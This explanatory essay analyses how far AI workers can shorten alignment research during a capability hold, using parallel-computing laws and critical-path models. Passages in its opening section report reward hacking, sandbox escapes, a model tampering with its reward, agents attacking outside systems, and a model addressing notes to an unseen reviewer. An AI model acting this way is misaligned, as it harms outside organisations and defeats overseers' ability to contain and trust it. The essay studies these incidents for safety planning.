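# How far AI labour can shorten the alignment research done during a hold on frontier AI capability

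## What a capability hold is and why its length matters

A capability hold is a period in which AI developers do not raise the general capability of their most advanced ("frontier") models but keep using the models they already have, especially for safety research. Current models can write code, run experiments and read the results, so during a hold they could supply a very large workforce for research on keeping stronger models under control. Estimates of how long this research would take range from a few months to several decades.

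A hold is narrower than a full halt to AI development, which would stop developers from training new systems and doing the research that leads to them. Under a hold, developers would forgo only the next step up in general capability. They could still train small models, retrain existing ones to test safety methods, and run their strongest model day and night. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications.

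Company leaders mostly speak of "pacing", which is weaker still, because capability keeps rising, only more slowly. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

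### What the research looks like

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Researchers study how bad behaviour arises in training, devise methods to prevent it, and test whether those methods work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a concrete case. Part of a model's training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in practice environments and a grader rewards success. Some environments have flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had already hacked in training or that reviewers had found hackable. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, with a second language model faking the responses of the computer systems.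 The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), attacked simulated companies' infrastructure and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions, but it does not claim that reward hacking is the only cause of such behaviour.

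### Why now, and not earlier or later

Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study.

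They also do a good deal of the work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. (An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself.)

Waiting longer to start a hold has its own danger. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. People who favour a hold therefore want it to cover the period when models can do research but nobody yet thinks they could cause a catastrophe.

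It is unclear how much of that stretch remains. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed its model Astra as the first to cross its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Labour and calendar time

A researcher-year is a unit of labour equal to the work one skilled human researcher does in a year. A hold's length is measured in calendar time, which passes at the same rate however many researchers are working.

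A hypothetical project needs nine researcher-years of work that people can divide freely, such as coding and analysis, and three month-long training runs, each designed using the result of the one before. Nine researchers finish the divisible work in a year and the whole project in fifteen months. A thousand AI workers, each as good and as fast as a human, finish the divisible work in a little over three days and the whole project in three months and three days. Ten thousand workers save just under three days more.

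OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures labour. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, about four times as much effort now goes into each human workday. The figure doesn't measure how much sooner a project ends, which is harder to determine.

Four things keep calendar time from shrinking as fast as labour grows:

- Dependent results. Some steps cannot start until an earlier step has given its answer. Anthropic's researchers could not have picked out their 80 environments before earlier training runs and reviews had exposed them as hackable.
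- Experiment time. A training run has a wall-clock time, the time that elapses from its start to its finish, and faults add to it. In February Anthropic threw away three days of RL training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one.
- Slow feedback from use. Some failures come to light only once a system has been working for a long time among real people and real computers. OpenAI has been going back over its models' activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.
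- Human checking. People have to satisfy themselves that a result is right. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged a training environment, a human had to rule on it, and by spring 2026 faults were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed sound warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training.

### What a month costs

The length of a hold matters because a developer that stops improving its models gives up revenue and its place among closely matched rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a mood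 among AI developers in July that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

If American AI development slowed, the US would not necessarily lose its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not follow American labs closely. Much of their speed comes from training on the outputs of American models, copying efficiency gains that others have proven, and picking up leaked ideas. If American labs held back each new model for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about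 six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would remove a sizeable part of the US lead but probably not all of it.

A hold is a harsher case than either, since the leaders would stop advancing. Given the present gap, Chinese labs would catch up with the American ones in little more than half a year if they kept up their pace, or later if they slowed because they had no new models to follow. That is a rough limit on how long American companies could hold alone, and it explains why proposals for longer holds usually include an international agreement.

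### The pauses of 2026

No frontier company has carried out a full hold. Anthropic and OpenAI did, however, stop parts of their own work several times during 2026.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults and put them back only after repair.

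OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters anywhere they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

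Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during evaluations. Most RL training had restarted by then, but some environments still needed human review.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as RL training, and it ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and blocked internet access from training.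 NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a company post of 30 November, which said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". In the same post, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

On the same day, Amodei disclosed the longest of these delays. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and better alignment, and Amodei cited no incident as the reason. Dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause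 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway, which nobody outside the company can yet rule out.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that works like a small-scale hold. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving the capabilities of future models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

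These pauses are imperfect trials of a hold, because a hold depends on AI systems working at full capacity on alignment, and OpenAI's pauses switched some of those systems off. In August the company was moving safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments ahead of the rest, so at least some of them had been waiting too. Its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) that it covers, which leaves less for research. The companies spent most of the time they gained on sandboxes, monitoring and security repairs, which a firm can do in weeks. The pauses were too short for a long chain of alignment experiments.

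### Asking for more time

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time", as quoted in Reece (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they did not call for a stop or a pause. They also did not specify a length of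 time.

Amodei wrote in the September essay that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He wants the time for research on alignment and on what happens inside models, for longer testing, and for better day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under his three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would finally seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to match it, as Financial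 Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported.

Amodei's year or two is extra time during which capability would keep rising, so it does not translate directly into the length of a hold. It does give a sense of scale. By comparison, the longest training delay either company had announced by early December was six weeks.

### The shortest useful hold and the longest possible one

The minimum useful hold is the shortest one that leaves time for the research its planners wanted to do. Its length depends on which research steps must wait for others, how long the experiments run, how long failures take to surface and how fast people can check results. The longest politically possible hold depends on different factors, such as the lead over rivals, the patience of investors, the law, and whether each party can verify that the others have stopped too.

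A hold may be shorter than the minimum time a project needs. In the invented project above, a six-week hold would end halfway through the second of three training runs, however many AI workers were available. Planners could then pick a smaller project that fits, or look for a way to get the answer without the third run.

Some people doubt that the length of a hold should be fixed in advance. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing is about labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. On her view, the length depends on how long it takes to meet those standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her remarks, added that there was no assurance OpenAI or Anthropic would allow themselves that time, and that market pressure would partly determine how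 long their efforts lasted.

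## Amdahl's law and the critical path of a research programme

The invented project above takes at least three months, however many workers join it. Computer designers met the same limit in the 1960s, when some of them proposed joining many processors together for more speed. The formulas that came out of that debate also apply to people and AI agents.

### Amdahl's law

The best known of these formulas is Amdahl's law:

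S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole project, S, which is its old duration divided by its new one. In the law, p is the share of the old duration spent on work that extra workers can shorten, and s is how many times faster they do that work. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If the old duration is 1, the new one is (1 − p) + p/s, so S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

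Suppose extra labour can shorten 90% of a 20-month project, so p = 0.9. If that part goes ten times faster, the project takes 3.8 months and the speed-up S is 5.3. If it goes a thousand times faster, the project takes just over two months and S is 9.9, which is less than double. S can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here, because the other two months remain however fast the rest goes.

The law comes from a short conference paper by Amdahl (1967), an IBM engineer who argued that a single fast processor was still a better choice than many processors working together. He reported that "housekeeping", or moving and arranging data, had made up about 40% of executed computer instructions for some ten years and seemed to be sequential by nature. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. From those figures, he estimated a maximum of five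 to seven times the speed of a sequential machine. The editors of an engineering magazine that reprinted the paper in 2007 remarked that it has no equations, so the formula is a later rendering of his argument.

Amdahl thought effort on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. This matters for AI labour because models can be faster than people as well as more numerous. If the serial share also goes r times faster, the law becomes S = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s). With p = 0.9, s = 1,000 and r = 5, the speed-up rises from 9.9 to about 48. But a model that reads and writes five times faster than a person gets r = 5 only on the thinking, and does not shorten a training run that lasts a month.

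Several authors now apply the law to AI agents. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats agents as the processors and routine subtasks as the divisible work. The novel part of a task corresponds to 1 − p, because one person has to think it through and adding agents doesn't help. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing a design, a tool that writes it twenty times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. Wang uses the 20% as an illustration and doesn't claim that it describes real projects.

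When the law is used to plan a hold, p depends on how many people were working to begin with. With nine researchers, the invented project has p = 0.8 (twelve months out of fifteen) and a ceiling of 5. With one researcher, the same project takes nine years and three months, p is about 0.97 and the ceiling is 37. The shortest the project can take is three months in both cases, and anyone choosing the length of a hold needs that figure. The ceiling is only useful together with the project's original duration.

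### Tasks that depend on one another

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed split between serial and parallel parts, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out. Research rarely divides so neatly. A programme may contain several lines of work that are each serial but can run at the same time. For example, one team can work through a sequence of training experiments while another works through a sequence of proofs.

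Computer scientists describe such a programme as a graph. Each task is a point, and an arrow runs from one task to another when the second needs the first one's result. Two numbers then sum up the graph:

- Total work, written T₁, is the time a single worker would need to do every task.
- The critical path, written T∞, is the length of the longest chain of tasks in which each needs the one before. It is also the time the programme would take with an unlimited number of workers.

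If one worker would take T₁ years to finish the programme, P workers would take at least T₁/P years, because they can't do more than P years of work in a year. They also can't finish sooner than T∞, the time needed for the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. The greatest possible speed-up over one worker is therefore T₁/T∞.

These are lower limits on the time. An upper limit comes from Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, who showed in 1974 that P workers need no more than

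T = T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/P

To prove the bound, suppose every task takes one unit of time and an unlimited workforce would finish in T∞ rounds. If P workers share the tasks of each round in turn, a round with n tasks takes n/P units, rounded up, and the rounding adds at most 1 − 1/P. Adding up the rounds gives the formula. The bound has the same form as Amdahl's law, with T∞/T₁ as the serial share. It can be pessimistic, because in practice some workers could start on other tasks instead of waiting for a round to end.

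Brent derived his bound for processors doing arithmetic, and assumed that every operation takes the same time and that fetching data and communicating take none. Neither assumption holds for researchers, so although the bound allows for the worst case in scheduling, it leaves out the time that researchers spend coordinating.

The critical path can also move when some tasks get faster. Suppose a programme has two chains. The first is twelve months of reading and reasoning, and the second is four months of reasoning plus five months of training runs. The first chain is the critical path because it takes twelve months and the second takes nine. If AI workers reason ten times faster than people, the first chain shrinks to 1.2 months and the second to 5.4. The second chain is now the critical path, and because most of it is training runs, a further tenfold gain in reasoning speed would save less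 than two weeks. Wang makes the related point that a faster tool may save no time if its output was already waiting for review.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this distinction in a deliberately simple model of alignment research. He supposed that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as able as people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people to a chain does not shorten it.

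The numbers are invented, and Soares said his real picture was more complicated. He also said that 25 years felt fast to him for the kind of theoretical work he had in mind.

Four people can work on the four chains at the same time, so the critical path is 25 years and the ceiling on the speedup is 1,000/25 = 40. Putting the chains' 10% share of the labour straight into Amdahl's law (p = 0.9) gives a ceiling of only 10, which would mean that the project takes at least a century. That calculation is wrong because it treats the chains as if they had to follow one another.

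With 180 workers, Brent's bound on the project's length is 25 + 975/180, or about 30 years, but a good schedule finishes in 25. Four workers start on the chains and the other 176 take a five-year piece each. After five years, four of the 176 start the last four pieces, which they finish by year ten. Only the chains remain after that, and they take until year 25.

Forty people can finish the project in 25 years, the same time a million would take, so 180 workers are far more than it needs. Four of the 40 work on the chains, and the other 36 each complete five of the 180 pieces.

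| Workers | Wrongly treating 10% as serial | Brent's upper bound | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 years | 122.5 years | 100 years |
| 40 | 122.5 years | 49.4 years | 25 years |
| 180 | 105 years | 30.4 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 100.1 years | 25.1 years | 25 years |

Soares was arguing against researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years off, the chains, which take 25 years, finish with a year to spare. If someone's research completes all 900 researcher-years of divisible labour at once but brings AGI two years closer, only 24 years are left and the chains can't finish in time. Soares called such a trade "a death sentence". The divisible labour was never the constraint, since 36 people could have done it during the 25 years the chains take.

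The conclusion depends heavily on the gap between the two numbers. If AGI were 40 years off, the same trade would not harm the project. If the chains had to follow one another, 26 years would have been too short from the start. The model also takes the workers' speed as given. Soares's 25 years are years of human thought, and a chain made purely of thought would take two and a half years if equally good workers thought ten times faster. The arithmetic can't show whether real alignment research has chains like these, or how much of them is thought.

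A capability hold reverses Soares's trade by adding time before AGI arrives. If AGI is 24 years off and the 25-year research chains start today, a one-year hold gives them just enough time to finish. A six-month hold leaves them half a year short, and adding workers during those six months doesn't change that.

### Coordination and duplicated effort

So far we have assumed that P workers do P times as much work as one. They rarely do, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work.

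Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, covers the first problem with a formula for computer systems. As Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability* recounts, he had first published it in 1993 as an extension of Amdahl's serial fraction. The output of P workers, relative to that of one, is

C = P / (1 + σ(P − 1) + κP(P − 1))

The first cost, σ (sigma), comes from workers queueing for something that only one of them can use at a time. The second, κ (kappa), comes from keeping everyone consistent, and it grows with the number of pairs of workers. Ten workers make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with σ as the serial share.

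If κ is above zero, output rises to a peak at P = √((1 − σ)/κ) workers and then falls. With σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.0001, the peak is at about 95 workers, who together produce 8.4 times as much as one. A thousand workers produce 5.0 times as much as one, which is less than ten workers produce (5.2). Gunther compares the consistency cost to Brooks's law, from the software engineer Fred Brooks, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

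Gunther's paper gives no values of σ and κ for research teams, but it classifies computing tasks by which of the two overheads they have, and the classification carries over fairly well. Searching a large body of text in parallel has neither overhead, and reading thousands of records of a model's behaviour for signs of deception is much the same job. Many users updating one shared database have both, and so would many agents editing one codebase. A planner with a very large AI workforce can avoid the falling part of the curve by adding agents to a project only up to the peak and assigning the rest to other projects. This limits the coordination overhead but doesn't shorten any project's critical path.

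Growth economists account for duplicated work by counting P researchers as P^λ, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. They usually call the loss "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, no work is duplicated. If λ is 0.5, a thousand researchers count as about 32, and Amdahl's law with p = 0.9 then gives a speed-up of 7.8, against 9.9 with no duplication.

Unlike Gunther's consistency penalty, this one never makes extra workers harmful. It doesn't lower the ceiling on the speedup either, but more workers are needed to get near it. In Soares's model, 36 people work on the divisible pieces. If λ were 0.5, the same work would take 1,296 people, which would be an unaffordable number of human alignment researchers but a modest number of AI agents. Soares made a similar allowance. He thought a more realistic way to get 900 useful researcher-years was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing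 the job correctly half the time. That is 20 years of salary for each useful year. With cheap AI labour the waste matters less, as long as somebody can tell the useful tenth from the rest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the limit differently, using a model from growth economics. In the model, efficiency gains act like population growth, because developers can run more automated researchers on the same hardware. Capability gains raise the ceiling on what that workforce can do but add no workers. If essential tasks lag behind, they eventually set the overall pace, however fast the other tasks progress. On this account, a hold would fix the ceiling, but the AI workforce could keep growing towards it if the rules still allowed efficiency research.

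### How much more fits into a fixed time

The analysis so far takes the project as given and works out how long it takes. But the length of a hold may well be set first. Governments or companies might agree on six months for political reasons, and researchers would then have to decide what to do with the time.

Gustafson (1988) asked this version of the question in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs had serial shares of 0.4–0.8%, for which Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The group measured speed-ups of 1,021 for a stress analysis of a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow.

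Nobody had broken the law. The group had made the problems bigger to suit the machine. Gustafson observed that scientists with a faster computer seldom run the old problem in less time. They use a finer grid or more time steps and wait about as long as before. The serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grew, while the parallel part grew about a thousandfold. He therefore held the running time fixed and counted how much work got done in it:

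Scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

Under Gustafson's law, the speedup from N processors is s′ + (1 − s′)N, where s′ is the share of the running time spent on serial steps. The speedup grows linearly with N and has no ceiling. If serial steps take up a tenth of a hold, a thousand workers get through about 900 times as much work as one worker would.

The contrast with Amdahl's ceiling of 10 comes partly from a difference in definitions. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson measures the serial share on the parallel run, whereas Amdahl measures it on the run with one processor. In the example above, a single worker would need 0.1 units of time for the serial steps and 900 for the rest, so Amdahl's serial share is about 0.01%. With that share and a thousand workers, Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 900.

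Gustafson's question leads to a different choice of project. It is the better question for a hold whose length is already settled, and it favours broad work made up of short tasks. Teams could test a method on many more environments than Anthropic's 80, or repeat each experiment enough times that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats this as a real gain but describes it as scaling up exploitation (more of the routine work), not exploration.

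The amount of work done can also be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the world of Soares's model gets a five-year hold and 184 human-speed workers. They finish all 180 pieces and the first five years of each chain, which comes to 920 of the 1,000 researcher-years. By Gustafson's measure this is a 184-fold speedup, since one worker would have done five researcher-years in the same time. But even with 92% of the labour done, none of the four chains is complete, so on Soares's assumptions nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. In a four-year hold, even the five-year pieces would be unfinished.

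### Steps nobody planned

All of these formulas assume a finished graph, which researchers don't have. They choose the third experiment after seeing the results of the second, and sometimes they find that the second was a mistake.

Failed attempts lengthen the critical path when a team tries ideas one at a time. Suppose a project has three steps that must be done in order, each attempt takes a month, and one idea in three works. A team that tries one idea at a time needs nine months on average. A team that tries ten independent ideas at once has a 98% chance that at least one works in any given month, so it needs just over three months on average. Abundant labour therefore shortens the part of the critical path that comes from failed attempts, provided the team has enough computing power to run ten experiments at once.

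The ten ideas have to be different, though. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together and the average goes back to nine months. Wang warns that different AI agents may share training data and mistaken beliefs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. This problem is probably worst with thousands of copies of one model.

A team can also start later steps before it has the results of earlier ones. In the same month as the first experiment, it runs a version of the second for each result the first might have, and a version of the third for each combination of results the first two might have. With ten possible results at each step, three steps take one month and 111 training runs, compared with three months and three runs if done in sequence. Even a developer with enough computing power for this can only prepare for results it has thought of.

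Mistakes found late do more damage, because everything built on the faulty result comes into question. Wang describes this for chip design, where changing one part means rerunning every check that depended on it. In his hypothetical example, a job takes 100 units of time, 70 of them for checking. A tool that writes designs twenty times faster reduces the total only to 81 if every check has to be redone. If three quarters of the checks still hold, the total falls to 32.5, including the time spent tracking which ones remain valid. Alignment researchers who learn during a hold that an early measurement was flawed would also have to repeat the checks that relied on it, which would add calendar time if those checks have to run one after another.

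Uncertainty about how long tasks take also raises the expected length of the project. Suppose each of Soares's four chains is independently equally likely to take 20 or 30 years. Each chain takes 25 years on average, but the project has to wait for the slowest. All four finish in 20 years only one time in sixteen, so the project takes a little over 29 years on average. A plan based on the average length of each chain will usually overrun, and the expected overrun grows with the number of chains.

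Planners may also make the opposite mistake and assume the project needs a chain of serial steps that it could do without. Soares advises putting serial work first, but one reader objected that this assumes somebody already knows where the labour should go, when that knowledge may itself come from the divisible work. If so, a large AI workforce could do some of its most useful work early in a hold, by trying many routes at once and finding one with a shorter chain.

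## Research steps that must wait for earlier results

Soares made up the numbers in his toy model, but he had reasons to expect long chains of dependent steps in real alignment research. His argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

Soares claims that alignment needs some labour that many people can share and some that they can't. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easy to share, because a thousand researchers can read a thousand transcripts at the same time. His clearest example of shareable labour was "AI psychologizing". If developers had built understandable minds and had good tools for looking inside them, enough researchers could work out what those minds were thinking. In 2022 Soares doubted that developers would meet those conditions.

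He thinks the work of finding the right concepts is harder to divide among researchers. They lack a theory of minds that would tell them how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, and he expects such a theory to take years of thought in which each step builds on the last. He also assumes that little calendar time will remain once developers have a rudimentary AGI, "a handful of years if we're lucky". He concludes that people will run out of time for the conceptual work, however many researchers work on the rest.

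Much alignment research mixes observation with theory. Soares's rule of thumb is that work is easier to do in parallel the closer it stays to the behaviour of present systems and the less it depends on a good theoretical framework.

### The historical examples

Soares uses the history of mathematics and physics to argue that conceptual work is hard to split up. He thinks Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) both needed someone to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years".

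Soares also describes a slower pattern, which he sees in analysis (the theory behind calculus), in the mathematical study of proof and in quantum physics. A field forms around ideas that are slightly wrong. Its students learn enough technique to see the problem clearly and are young enough to find a new approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

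Einstein and Grothendieck worked less alone than his phrase suggests. Einstein had the central idea, that gravity and acceleration feel the same, in 1907 and published the finished equations in late 1915. He needed the mathematics of curved space, which had existed since the 1850s, but lacked it until his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912. Grothendieck ran a large seminar near Paris through the 1960s, and colleagues and students wrote up thousands of pages with him. An assistant as well read as current AI models might have saved Einstein a year or more. Still, in both cases one person had to see the subject differently before others could help.

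The slower pattern may apply differently to AI systems. Raising a new human generation takes about 25 years, whereas a model starts each session without being committed to the theory it worked on last week. But all its copies learned from the existing literature, so they may share its subtle errors.

### Theory and engineering

One reader objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics or theory, which are unusually serial. The reader argued that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. Someone else replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once a framework exists, a very large number of engineers could build on it at the same time.

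Experiments suggest that AI agents working in parallel can shorten some engineering work, mainly on larger jobs. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), agents repaired software made of separate modules, each with five bugs and a written specification of how it connects to the others. With 32 modules, a coordinated team cut the modelled completion time from 15.3 minutes for a single agent to 4.1 minutes, at about twice the input cost. With four modules, the team was slower than one agent (3.5 minutes against 2.4). The speedup on the 32-module job fell from about 3.7 times to 2.4 times when checking the work took five minutes.

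In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents searched in parallel for routes that would not collide, but they still had to commit to routes, find conflicts and repair them one step after another. A team starting from scratch needed at least three rounds to settle routes for three agents. This was close to an ideal case, since somebody had already divided the problem and specified every boundary. A single model that reliably wrote a correct full plan in one go would skip those rounds.

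Another reply to Soares went further, arguing that little of the alignment work then under way was really serial. On this view, conceptual research was confused because it had no real systems to study, and without data nobody could tell progress from a convincing mistake. The reply has held up well. Anthropic's finding that reward hacking in training can make a model willing to attack computer systems is partly conceptual, and it came from observing a model. Observation can therefore shorten a chain of ideas by ruling out wrong ones early, though it won't necessarily supply the right ones.

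### Researchers who do not "stack"

In 2023 Soares added a second argument, that alignment researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if four times as many of them finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed that people who joined the field with a strong vision of their own usually set off in a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, did not speed each other up, and newcomers with their own ideas did not speed up either programme. Soares guessed that good support might double the pace of one person with a strong vision. He thought it was normal and healthy for researchers in a young field to work in separate directions.

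The field's small size may have been part of the trouble. A commenter with experience in academia estimated, from personal impressions, that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers see a new problem the same way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. If that is right, ten newcomers, who form 45 pairs, will probably include no good match, while fifty newcomers, who form 1,225 pairs, should include between one and six.

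Copies of one AI model have the same training, which should make it much easier for them to work within the same framework but also makes them a poor substitute for a hundred independent visionaries.

It matters less that results from different research directions don't combine if only one direction needs to succeed. The value of research ideas may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are worth far more than the typical one. Suppose that ideas become four times as rare each time their value doubles. The best of 100 independent attempts is then worth about nine times the average attempt, and the best of 10,000 about 89 times. If value instead followed a bell curve, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts would only raise the best one from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Large numbers of independent attempts therefore help most in fields where breakthroughs are rare and very valuable,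 and alignment theory could well be one.

One suggestion for speeding up serial research was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager. It assumed that each team had a 1% chance of success, so a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would almost certainly have one.

Running more attempts in parallel does not shorten any one of them. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a successful attempt takes three to seven years, with every length equally likely. A thousand teams would produce about ten successes, and the first would arrive after 3.4 years on average. Adding more teams could not bring that below three years, so a one-year hold would end before any attempt succeeded.

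### Running the branches in advance

Parallel labour can also speed up a chain of experiments if teams run every possible next experiment before the current result is in, as in the earlier example with 111 training runs.

If each experiment has b possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment, doing k steps at once takes

1 + b + b² + … + b^(k−1) = (b^k − 1)/(b − 1) experiments.

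If each step has four possible outcomes, 1,365 teams can do six steps at once, and 5,461 teams can do seven. The durations for a chain of twelve one-month steps are as follows.

| Teams | Steps done at once | Months for twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 21 | 3 | 4 |
| 85 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,365 | 6 | 2 |
| 5,461 | 7 | 2 |
| 5,592,405 | 12 | 1 |

Running one more step at the same time takes about four times as many teams, so the number of steps that can run together grows only with the logarithm of the workforce. The first few teams save most of the time. Twenty-one teams cut a year to four months, while going from 1,365 to 5,461 saves nothing more on a chain of this length. Almost all of the work is wasted, since only six of the 1,365 experiments are on the path the results actually take.

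Betting on the most likely outcome takes far fewer teams. Processor designers use the same method when they build chips that predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. If researchers guess each result correctly 70% of the time, six teams can run six steps along the guessed path at the same time. Any steps that follow a wrong guess are wasted, so the teams complete 2.9 useful steps a month on average. Covering every branch gives twice as many useful steps but needs more than 200 times as many teams.

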